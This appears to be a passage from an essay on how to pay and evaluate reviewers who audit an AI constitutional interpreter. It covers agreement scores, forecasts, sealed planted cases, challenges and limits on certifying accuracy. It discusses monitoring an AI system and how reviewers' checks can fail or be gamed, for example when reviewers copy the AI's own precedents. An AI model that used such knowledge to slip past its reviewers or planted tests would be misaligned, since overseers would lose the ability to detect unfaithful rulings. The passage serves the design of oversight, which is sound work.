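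Written reasons make agreement more informative. On the original panel, two careful reviewers both flag 73 rulings in 1,000, of which 64 are unfaithful. Suppose each must name one of ten possible faults for every ruling they flag. If both name the real fault when there is one and choose at random when the ruling is faithful, they will give the same reason for all 64 unfaithful rulings but only about one of the nine faithful ones. A ruling that both flag for the same reason is then 99% likely to be unfaithful, compared with 88% when they give no reasons. Qiu and colleagues' method could score longer explanations, although shared wording can also raise those scores. Neither approach helps if both reviewers make the same mistake for the same reason.

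Each reviewer would forecast what share of a different panel will flag the ruling, and the payer would score her forecast with the quadratic rule. Honesty would be her best strategy even if she shared no prior with anyone, because her forecast has a real outcome. Lehmann describes a related experiment in which Atanasov and colleagues scored people's judgments of unlikely events against the group's combined estimate. This improved accuracy about as much as scoring them against what actually happened.

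The planted cases need the most preparation. When the founding text is adopted, its authors would write several hundred imaginary disputes, decide them independently, and seal the ones on which they agree. The payer would later slip rulings on these disputes into the reviewers' work, some faithful and some not. He can reuse the cases with AI reviewers that he resets, but must retire each one after a human reviewer has seen it. Cases will also become dated, and one about obsolete technology will be easy to recognise as a test.

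He must examine the results article by article. If he planted violations evenly across all the articles in the illustration's last column, precedent-following reviewers would catch 95% of them on most articles and 2% on the misread ones. Their overall rate would be 76%, which is close enough to the original 80% that it wouldn't alarm anyone. Even three planted violations per article would help, since a reviewer who catches 80% of violations would miss all three less than 1% of the time.

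### Does scoring by agreement punish the principled dissenter?

Suppose one reviewer keeps reading the founding text after everyone else has switched to precedent. She catches 80% of the unfaithful rulings, compared with 31% for her colleagues, but her average agreement score is 0.070 and theirs is 0.156. A payer who looks only at the total score would therefore penalize her.

Her score averages +0.117 on articles where precedent is right and −0.117 on articles where it is wrong. A reviewer who flags rulings at random averages zero on every article. A clearly negative score on a few articles therefore suggests that she is reading carefully and disagrees with her colleagues about what those articles mean. After about 25 shared rulings on one misread article, her score there would be roughly two standard errors below zero. With many articles, a few scores will be this low by chance, so the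 payer should read her reasons before drawing any conclusion.

Her forecasts can also show that she is careful. If she knows the precedents, she can flag a ruling, predict that her colleagues will pass it, and earn nearly the highest possible score for that prediction. A reviewer who never reads can only forecast the average of 11% every time, which gives an average squared error of about 0.078.

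This partly answers Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel's complaint that payments for agreement replace judging with guessing. Their ideal is the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary judge Hercules, who has unlimited time and looks for the interpretation that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. A reviewer who must match her colleagues to be paid has a reason to stop looking for that interpretation. The combined scheme asks her separately to guess what another panel will say and to judge what the text requires. This works only if her pay doesn't depend on whether her verdicts match her colleagues'. The planted cases can instead give her a reason to judge carefully, because she can't tell which rulings are planted.

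The reviewer also needs a way to have her objections heard. Hasday describes a system that minor league baseball tested, in which a human umpire calls each pitch and each team can appeal a few calls to an automated umpire. A team loses a challenge only if it was wrong, so it does best to challenge only clear mistakes. Reviewers could have similar challenges, each forcing a full review of a ruling. With three challenges, a reviewer who challenged every ruling in which she found a fault would be right 47% of the time and could expect to make about six challenges before running out. If she challenged only when she was 88% sure, and was right that often, she could expect to make about 24.

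The people who decide these challenges must work from the founding text and the drafting records, because a panel that follows precedent would reject the challenges that matter most. They will also hear from reviewers with eccentric theories, who may score the same as a reviewer who has found a real misreading. The payer can use the scores to tell whether a dissenter is consistent and well informed, but still has to find out whether she is right.

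A dissenter who rejects the adopters' own sealed answers would lose money on the planted cases. That seems fairer than penalising her for disagreeing with her colleagues, since her job is to apply the adopters' text. But it assumes that the adopters' answers are correct, which is legally disputed, because some theories of interpretation allow that people can misjudge what their own words require.

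### What should the payer use the scores for?

These methods are best used to choose which rulings get a deeper review, because a wrong choice only wastes time. On the original panel, at least one of two careful reviewers flags 267 rulings in 1,000, and those include 96 of the 100 unfaithful ones. A random selection of the same size would include about 27. The payer should also send for deeper review any rulings on which the panels disagree sharply, and a random sample of those that everyone passed. In the illustration, 50 randomly chosen rulings that a reviewer had passed would include about one unfaithful ruling at the start and ten at the end. An increase like that would suggest that reviewers were missing more, as long as the people doing the deeper review hadn't learned from the same precedents.

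Finding careless reviewers is nearly as good a use of these methods. Someone who scores about zero on every article, makes poor forecasts and misses planted violations is probably not reading. But the scores must cover a long period. With a test based on about 150 shared rulings, one careful reviewer in 20 would fail by bad luck, so anyone who fails should first be tested again. High scores don't prove that reviewers are careful, since reviewers who all rely on the same easy clue would also get them.

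Using these methods to set pay is more doubtful. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for them is too sparse and weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business yet. For human reviewers, a flat fee with a bonus for correct answers on planted cases is easier to explain, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that it is also harder to exploit. Adding a small payment for accurate forecasts would not put pressure on anyone's verdict. Training AI reviewers to agree would gradually remove the differences between panels that the scheme depends on.

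The payer shouldn't remove reviewers because of low agreement scores. He could lose a principled dissenter, and each removal changes the group he scores everyone else against. Once all the reviewers who read the text are gone, new reviewers who read it will look like outliers. Repeated failures on planted cases are a better reason to remove a reviewer, as long as the reviewer can see the cases afterwards and argue that the sealed answers were wrong.

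The scores are least suitable for certifying that the interpreter is faithful. Hasday describes three ways to show that an AI judge is more accurate than a human one, one of which is that everyone accepts that it is, as they do with automated umpires. But those umpires use equipment that measures a pitch to within a fraction of an inch, and no comparable instrument exists for interpreting a constitution.

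The second way is to compare the AI judge with an outside standard. Hasday suggests testing whether it predicts the decisions of human appeal judges better than lower-court judges do. That could work when the interpreter is first introduced, but if its rulings are final, there will be no new human appeal decisions to compare it with.

The third is to show that the AI judge follows a process likely to produce accurate decisions, such as reproducing what a majority of qualified judges would decide. Hasday bases this on the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, if its members judge independently and are each right more often than wrong. Reviewers who have all learned from the interpreter's rulings don't judge independently, and they are usually wrong on the misread articles.

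Sealed cases could support a limited certificate of accuracy. If the interpreter decided 300 of them without a mistake, the payer could be 95% confident that its error rate on disputes of that kind was below about 1%. He could repeat the test every few years to check that it still gave the same answers. But the adopters sealed only disputes they agreed on, so the certificate wouldn't cover questions they disagreed on or never considered.
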